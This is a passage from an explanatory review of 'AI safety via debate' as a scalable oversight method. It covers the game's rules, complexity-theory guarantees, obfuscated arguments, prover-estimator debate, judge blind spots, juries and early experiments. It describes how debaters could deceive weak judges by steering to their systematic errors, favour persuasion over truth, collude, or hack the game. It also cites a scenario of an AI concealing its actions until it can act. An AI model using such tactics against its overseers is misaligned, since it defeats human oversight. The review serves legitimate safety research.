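# Why AI safety via debate may fail under fast takeoff: capability gaps, persuasion and collusion

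## How debate works and what a fast takeoff is

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made debate one of its research agendas.

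Debate has to work for systems far stronger than their judges, so its success depends partly on how quickly such systems appear and how large each step up in ability is. The usual name for this rise in ability is takeoff.

### Why human approval runs out

Developers can teach a model a task by training it to imitate a person's demonstration. Some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate, but people can still recognise success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip with controls that no person could operate. People instead compare the model's attempts, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human preferences, and the score that the model learns to increase is its reward.

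Approval of this kind is a good training signal only while people can tell good work from bad. If an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, or a plan rests on reasoning the rater cannot follow, the rating measures how good the work looks. A model that produces convincing errors then scores as well as one that produces correct answers, and if convincing errors are easier to produce, training favours them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

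Alignment is the task of bringing a system's behaviour into line with human goals. Irving and colleagues call it a "training-time problem" because the behaviour and incentives of a finished system are hard to repair, so the training signal has to be right while the model is learning. UK AISI describes the same difficulty as scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding a superhuman system when people cannot efficiently judge its behaviour or the justification it offers.

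One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first system's answers. A person may recognise an error that a critic points out, even if they would never have found it alone. But the critic may also be wrong, or may allege a flaw that the person cannot assess, so someone then has to check the criticism. Irving and colleagues extended this process into a debate, in which each side attacks the other's claims until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.

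### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

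The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language for choosing the winner. *AI safety via debate* suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Debate is zero-sum, so if one debater wins with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*, and no change in play can help both. Irving and colleagues also consider a graded version, in which the judge gives one debater a score *a* between −1 and 1 and the other receives −*a*. They consider it because a player who is losing a win-or-lose game has an incentive to gamble, as when a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. In a debate, the gamble might be a misleading claim. A graded score penalises gambles that make the expected result worse.

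In one example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks better, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each of these statements could have reversed the verdict by raising a fact the judge had overlooked. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns.

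The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. If Alice had answered Bob's "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because she would have conceded that Bali beat Alaska. Debaters lose for switching so that they learn, over many rounds of training, to open with their best answer.

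The rules also differ from those of a courtroom or a school debating contest. The debaters choose which answers to defend, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may argue for the same answer. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unintuitive. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one.

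Some questions require changes to the debate format. If the material is too large for the judge to read, such as a huge photograph or the whole web, the debaters may reveal small pieces of it, as long as they cannot fake them. If nobody can settle the question within the limit, a debater may say so but must defend that claim against its opponent. Otherwise, claiming ignorance would always be safe. If the system has to act in the world, as a robot does, each action gets its own debate.

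### Self-play and the place of debate in training

The debaters learn through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. By 2018 self-play had produced superhuman Go and chess programs, and Irving and colleagues hoped to use it for debate. Both copies argue badly at first, and Alice has to be only slightly better than Bob to win. As she improves, Bob has to improve to keep up, so the training gets harder without anyone having to write a graded series of lessons.

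Self-play also keeps the two sides equal, which matters because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. When both debaters run on the same weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does), the difference in their ability, called the debater gap, is close to zero. Some asymmetry remains because one side speaks first. Irving and colleagues suggest that developers measure the resulting advantage and remove it, for example by having both sides speak at once or by playing each question twice with the order reversed.

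Paying people to judge every round of this training would be too expensive. In the 2018 proposal, people judge a sample of the debates, and another model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the rest. This model can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

After training, the debate is optional. A user can ask a question and the model can stop after its opening answer, the second of the five rules, because training was meant to produce a model whose opening answers would survive an attack. UK AISI's plan departs from this original design by continuing the debates and the retraining while the system is in use, because a trained model may behave differently when it meets unfamiliar questions, or may have behaved well in training only to avoid correction. The plan covers a research assistant inside an AI company. UK AISI chose this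 setting because a few wrong answers there should do little damage.

### The central claim

The whole method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the subject, the judge and the strength of the debaters.

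An informal game gave some support to this claim. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They may say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel, and the revealed pixel is always genuine. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to invent another explanation, perhaps that the green patch is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, and each new lie has to fit more facts, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. "AI safety via debate" reports that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game, though it includes no formal experiment with the game.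 It also concedes that a reader could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

If the central claim is true, three further hopes become reasonable. The first concerns the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every such equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would let the opponent win. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to an equilibrium and stay there, and that debaters trained this way will be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

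None of this is guaranteed. "AI safety via debate" describes a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose their skill at catching lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. The paper's optimism rests partly on a result from complexity theory, which shows that a judge with modest computing power can in principle decide very hard questions by watching perfect players, but real debaters will not be perfect and real judges make mistakes.

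### Fast takeoff and discontinuous takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. He called the takeoff slow if the transition takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, sets out the simple equation behind his analysis:

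rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once machines reached human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the machines would do much of the work of improving themselves. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author found the case weak because effort on many projects increases all the time without any of them growing large enough to rival the rest of the world.

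Bostrom's categories depend on two thresholds, human-level intelligence and superintelligence, that nobody can locate exactly. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses economic output instead. By its definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it in a study for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a doubling in one year means 100 per cent. A slow takeoff would still be an upheaval without precedent in modern history, but it would give some warning. In a fast takeoff, output would double in one year without first completing a four-year doubling. Kokotajlo checked whether estimates of world output going back to prehistory fit the same four-to-one pattern and found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000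 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, rejected the economic framing in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In his main scenario, economic growth stays near 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, so the change never appears in output figures. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep a very capable system from affecting economic statistics. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* avoids part of this objection by measuring what AI is able to do instead of how much it is used. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

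The meaning of "fast" has also shifted. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a classic fast view in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of fully automating AI research. Bostrom would have called that pace moderate. Even in the view she labels slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. For the purpose of supervising AI, a takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman before people can adapt their safeguards, such as by training better judges or repairing a debate method that has started to fail.

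A takeoff is discontinuous when one generation of systems is far more capable than the last, regardless of how much time separates them. If twenty generations of a model appear within a year, each slightly better than the one before, the takeoff is fast but continuous. If a laboratory spends ten years on the successor to a human-level system, and the successor is vastly superhuman, the takeoff is discontinuous but slow in calendar time. Writers have often conflated speed with continuity. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean smooth, since a smooth takeoff might well be over sooner.

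The distinction matters for any plan in which today's trusted models help to supervise tomorrow's. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, whose authors present that position without fully accepting it, argues that such a plan is more likely to work when progress is continuous, even if takeoff is fairly fast, because each model then has to oversee only a slightly stronger one. A discontinuous jump could produce a system able to get past every safeguard in place. Yudkowsky argues that even smooth progress in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, because an AI that could conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while a slightly better AI that was certain of concealing everything would have reason to act.

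### Three ways debate could fail

The debaters may be so much more capable than the judge that the judge can no longer follow their arguments or tell which side is right. Training to win may reward persuasion over honesty, because debaters are rewarded for the judge's verdict rather than for telling the truth. The two debaters may also collude to reach an outcome they both prefer, making the judge less accurate.

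Irving and colleagues raised the problems of capability gaps, persuasion and collusion in their 2018 paper, "AI safety via debate". They asked whether people just believe what they want to hear and whether human judges would understand the debates at all. They acknowledged that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous", and they described how a debater might hack the software that runs the game so that both sides win forever.

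## Why a weak judge might be enough, in theory

A judge who could never work out an answer may still be able to tell which of two debaters is right about one small part of it. Irving and colleagues made this idea precise in 2018 using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Their result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and most later theoretical work has tried to relax one of these assumptions.

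### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question 50 symbols long, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps finishes in 2,500, while one whose steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, takes about a quadrillion. Each additional symbol doubles the exponential algorithm's steps.

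P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given number is prime.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is tedious to answer by hand, but anyone told that 89 is a factor can confirm it with one division, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. No known method for ordinary computers finds factors in polynomial time, but checking a proposed factor is easy even when the number has hundreds of digits.

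PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The algorithm can reuse its memory, so it can work through exponentially many cases one at a time. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of its state stays short. PSPACE contains P and NP. Most researchers believe it is far larger than both, although nobody has proved that it even differs from P.

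### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, which reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

If *H* answers questions alone, it can solve only problems in P. If a debater, Alice, can show *H* a proof *x*, *H* can solve problems in NP, because Alice can search for the proof and *H* only has to check it. If a second debater, Bob, can then reply with *y*, the answer is "yes" when there is some *x* that convinces *H* for every *y* Bob could give. Each further statement adds another "there is some" if Alice makes it, or "for every" if Bob does.

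| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H* accepts the question | P |
| One | some *x* makes *H* accept | NP |
| Two | some *x* makes *H* accept for every reply *y* | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A fixed number *n* | Alice can make *H* accept after *n* alternating statements | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | Alice can make *H* accept, in a debate whose length may grow with the question | PSPACE |

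The theorem, which concerns the bottom row, says that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both sides play optimally in a debate with polynomially many statements. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating "there is some" and "for every" clauses. Alice makes the choices in the "there is some" clauses, and Bob makes them in the "for every" clauses. If the whole chain is true, Alice has a good reply to everything Bob can do, and if it is false, Bob has a good reply to everything she can do.

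Go illustrates why this works. Two experts who disagree about whether the first player can force a win may settle it by playing, and a novice who can't evaluate the moves can still check that they follow the rules and count the score.

The theorem therefore sets no limit on the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. The debaters may be exponentially more capable, and extra ability on both sides can only bring their play closer to optimal. The judge just needs to be able to carry out the last, simple check.

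### Counting primes by debate

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* binary digits. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about the square root of that many steps, which is still exponential. A judge limited to polynomial time cannot count the primes but can decide a debate about how many there are.

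The method is the same for small numbers. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice lies and says there are seven.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. Alice divides the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
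3. Alice divides the two into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last figure.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15.
5. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge only added small numbers and tested one of them. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong and her halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. If she had said six, the correct count, and divided it correctly, Bob could only have led her to another true statement. Narrowing the dispute to a single number takes four divisions for sixteen numbers, twenty for about a million, and a hundred for 2¹⁰⁰.

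The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state after all the steps and after half of them, Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The method fails if the process involves chance. Irving and colleagues offer all of these results only as analogies, to show that the judge need not be what limits a system trained by debate. They don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

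### Assumptions behind the proof

The prime-counting debate exposes Alice's lie because Bob can find the error, he always disputes the half that contains it, and the judge knows that 15 is not prime. Alice's lie would succeed if Bob disputed a correct half or if the judge thought that 15 was prime. The theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can find the error by recounting the primes in every range before he speaks.

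Real debaters have limited computing power, and from 2020 onwards most of the theory has dealt with errors that they cannot find.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem seen in experiments with this kind of branching debate. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small pieces, at least one of them false. Both debaters could know that the argument was wrong without being able to locate the error. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

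The standard example, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues repeat in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), again uses primes. In it, a number *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard those factors are to find.

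Alice claims that *x* is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which one. He guesses a range, Alice splits it into ten more, and he guesses again. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor of *x*. The judge confirms this, and Alice wins. If *x* were 8,633, Bob would soon find the factor 89, and Alice would lose.

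Bob could make his case here by taking the judge through the Miller–Rabin test, if the rules let him present his own argument. The example represents harder situations in which a debater has good reason to think a conclusion is false but no short way to prove it.

The judge can't fix this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long and correct argument. If the judge always sides with Alice instead, she can win by obfuscating. Either way the central claim of debate fails, because telling the lie takes little computation and refuting it takes more than anyone has. Obfuscation arose without anyone planning it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that training may drift towards it in some settings.

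### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate as a way around the problem. It is called doubly efficient because the judge has to do little work and an honest debater has to be able to win with a realistic amount of computation.

They achieve this by dropping the repeated splitting. Alice has to write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob never has to search for an error inside a claim that Alice hasn't unpacked. Alice's trick with the huge number no longer works, since she would need to write a line for every possible factor, and there are far too many. An honest debater who says that *x* is not prime needs to write out only the steps of the Miller–Rabin test.

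Doubly-efficient debate guarantees that an honest debater with an efficient strategy can always win, but it requires a long argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate with computer code. In the older, branching form of debate, one AI submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, not the rest of the code. Under doubly-efficient debate, the first AI would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

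So the method still works only if there is a complete written argument that people could follow at every step, and the debater can produce it. That rules out many of the problems people wanted debate for.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then tried to bring back the branching and keep the protection against obfuscation. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the error. He only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The game runs as follows:

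1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a "yes" or "no" drawn at random with that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance of each combination of true and false.
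4. Bob's new figures may imply a different probability for the main claim from the one he gave before. Alice wins the difference if she named its direction correctly and pays it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes at each level.
6. At the lowest level, the judge's own verdict takes the place of Bob's new figures.

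Suppose Alice has made a false claim and divided it into ten subclaims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which, so Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. This is consistent with his earlier estimate that the main claim is false, so Alice wins nothing for inconsistency. She then has to pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice when she can't find the error either.

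#### The guarantee

The theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of levels, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors. If Alice is honest and can answer all her own subclaims correctly, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

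where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If Bob plays this well, an Alice who earns close to the honest payoff must be answering almost every question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had succeeded.

Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the proof bounds how much more. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and over a billion with ten, as in the example above, so in theory it is better to split each claim into very few parts.

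#### Stability

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the sensitivity ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The majority would disappear only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were overturned, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

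A mathematical proof is much more fragile, because one bad step ruins it. If a proof has 100 necessary steps, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being the single bad one, the proof is certain to fail, which makes ρ equal to 100. A dishonest Bob can exploit this by expressing a little doubt about every step, so that he is never far wrong about any of them but still rejects the whole proof. The game's rising stakes are meant to counter this, since an honest Alice eventually wins back more than she has lost. But the more fragile the argument, the more steeply the stakes have to rise and the weaker the training signal.

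Training would need about a million debates to catch one hidden flaw by searching blindly through ten subclaims at each of six levels. With prover-estimator debate, it would need on the order of ρ⁶ debates, which is 64 if ρ is 2. If all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10 and the number is again a million.

If Alice knows the right answer but has only unstable arguments for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safer kind of error, because it makes the protocol reject some truths but does not make it accept falsehoods. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

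An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three co-authors who joined later found and corrected. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average across questions, so a judge may get a particular debate wrong. It also covers only whether answers are correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who answer honestly can still disclose information they should not.

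### How good the judge has to be

All of these protocols break a hard question into small ones and leave one of those to the judge. UK AISI likewise describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. The judge therefore needs a minimum level of ability. In the prime-counting debate, the judge has to be able to add and to check whether one number is prime. A great mathematician would judge no better than anyone else with those two abilities, and better debaters can't make up for a judge who lacks either. The theorems do not show what this minimum is for questions about medicine, politics or the safety of an AI system.

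If the judge's mistakes are random, the judge only needs to be right more than half the time. Suppose a judge is right about the last step 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 101 such judges, each making independent mistakes, is right about 98 per cent of the time, but that falls to about 2 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. This result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician.

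*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the human judge as an oracle that a larger procedure can query and whose answers are somewhat random. Repeating a question enough times corrects for the randomness, but not for a systematic error, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time. In a comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating an enormous computation, which could in principle be done without debate by putting every small question to the judge. If people are biased, even that complete computation may give a bad result, in which case imitating it accurately through debate doesn't help.

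#### One blind spot can be enough

Debate also makes systematic errors more harmful than they would be in an ordinary test, because the debaters choose which small question the judge has to answer. Imagine a judge who correctly identifies whether each number below 128 is prime, except that he believes 91 (7 × 13) is prime. He would score over 99 per cent on a test covering all these numbers. But a dishonest debater could claim that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31, and narrow the debate to whether 91 is prime, which the judge would get wrong.

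In a debate, however, Alice can say that there are 32 primes and count 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly disputes the half containing the error each time, and after seven divisions they reach 91, where the judge decides for Alice. If Alice had honestly said 31, a dishonest Bob could have led her to the same number and won. So the false answer beats the true one every time, even though the judge has only one mistaken belief.

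In 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata studied this weakness in branching debate protocols, calling it judge hacking. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they found that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. Debate therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst question to which a debater can steer the discussion, which may be low even when average accuracy is high. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training AI agents against human reviewers removes the research mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones they miss. The accompanying post adds that debate lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

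Judges do make errors that lean in one direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic mistakes when they check the work of more capable models. For AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70 per cent of errors came from accepting a wrong answer. An honest opponent can point out the flaw in a wrong answer, but as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes, this helps only if the judge recognises it. The same difficulty affects the 2018 proposal's rule that judges should vote against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) objects that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

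#### Diverse juries

Voudouris and his co-authors argue that juries could reduce the danger if their members have different blind spots. Suppose one judge is wrong only about 91, another only about 51 and another only about 119. A majority of the three is right about every number, so Alice cannot convince the jury of her extra prime. If all three believed that 91 is prime, the jury would be no better than a single judge.

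*SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for cases in between. If *K* judges are each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is *c*, the variance of the panel's error is

(1/*K*) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*c*].

Each added judge reduces the variance when the judges' errors are uncorrelated (*c* = 0), but has no effect when they are perfectly correlated (*c* = 1). Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of about 0.44 reduce the variance only as much as two independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), whose title describes roughly this case, found that correlated errors undermine panels of language models. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best single judge.

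These panels judged answers without facing debaters who were trying to exploit them, so they test only part of the proposal. The results do suggest that a diverse jury is difficult to assemble from current language models, which share much of their training data. In the first tests of juries in debate, by Carro and colleagues, discussion among judges improved accuracy only in panels with diverse members. A debater can still beat a good jury by finding a question on which most jurors are wrong.

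### Whether training finds the right strategy

The remaining assumption is that both debaters play optimally. Self-play is supposed to bring them close to this and keep them evenly matched. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes that if they are unevenly matched, the stronger debater will often win even from a position that favours the weaker one. But evenly matched debaters can both be far from optimal. If Bob argues badly, his failure to challenge a statement is little evidence that it is true.

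The theorems show that good strategies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. For example, the prover-estimator proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that adjusts his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof establishes only that the resulting strategy is small enough for a real Bob to use.

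Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theoretical researchers as a whole have focused on whether a judge can check that a model computes the right function, and largely neglected whether the model can learn that function from the judge's verdicts. They also doubt that complexity classes capture the difference between people and advanced AI, since even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. Its advantage is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't.

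In this model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. The other, the responder, argues against it, and the judge then announces a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. At first they know only a range of possible judges, so they have to learn how the actual judge decides as they go. Learning succeeds if the proposer gives few wrong answers in total.

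One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. After the first argument, the judge always announces the true answer. After the second, the judge repeats whatever the responder says. Neither debater knows which argument is which. If the responder always contradicts the proposer, the proposer wins only with the true answer and the first argument. It drops each losing combination and tries another, failing 1.5 times on average before it settles on the truth. If the responder always agrees instead, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. That combination wins, so the proposer keeps giving the wrong answer forever. On average, at least a quarter of its answers are wrong, however long training lasts.

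Even a responder that always agrees satisfies the standard used in earlier theory, which rates a strategy by its losses in the worst case. In that case, the proposer is always right and has an argument nobody can refute, so the responder loses every round whether it agrees or contradicts. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses the responder could have avoided, known as regret, which fixes the problem in this example. A responder trained on actual wins would probably also learn that contradicting wins more often, so the example is a stronger objection to the old standard than to training in practice.

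They also give a second example, in which using regret does not solve the problem. Two possible truths differ on only one question, so a single verdict on that question distinguishes them. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, but opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even when both use regret-optimal strategies.

Lechner and colleagues also let the judge make mistakes. In ordinary online learning, if a small share of the labels is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about that share. In learning from debate, the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. Suppose the best learner makes *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. A suitable strategy makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. These bounds apply even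 when the debaters cooperate.

These are all small, artificial problems built to show that a failure is possible. They don't show how often it would happen with language models. Earlier work gives some reassurance about training because it includes efficient strategies whose average play approaches an equilibrium. But Lechner and colleagues note that those results rest on the assumptions that the debaters need not learn how the judge decides and that the answer at equilibrium is correct.

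Their suggestion that developers explore cooperative training is also problematic, because the cooperating debaters in the model share the goal of finding the true answer, while debate was designed for systems whose goals nobody can vouch for. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that without opposed rewards, two debaters have an incentive to work together even when doing so makes the result less accurate.

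## What happens when weaker judges decide debates

The theorems assume perfect debaters, so only experiments can show how well debate works with imperfect ones. In most experiments so far, researchers have had existing language models debate questions with known answers and counted how often a weaker judge picked the right answer. The debaters aren't trained on the judge's verdicts, so these experiments test whether a debate helps a judge find the truth, but not how debaters would behave after being trained to win.

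### Two kinds of judge gap

In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted to test debaters that were more capable than their judge, but most AI systems were still less capable than people. So they showed the debaters something the judge could not see and limited how much of it the debaters could reveal. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This information gap puts a judge who hasn't read a story, for example, at a disadvantage against debaters who have, even if all of them are equally clever.

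An ability gap arises when the judge and the debaters see the same material but the judge is worse at reasoning about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) argued that debate needs testing across ability gaps too, because superhuman systems will probably surpass people in logic, mathematics and creativity as well as in how much they have read. An information gap is also easier to close, because a judge can use a missing fact as soon as a debater states it but may learn nothing from hearing reasoning they can't follow.

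Researchers compare debate with two simpler methods. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 50 per cent of questions. This setup imitates the worst case of training on human approval, in which people cannot tell true answers from false ones. Consultancy is a weak baseline, so a debate that beats it may still be no better than letting the judge answer alone.

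### Experiments with hidden information

The first debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The debaters were search programs that tried out thousands of possible continuations before each move.

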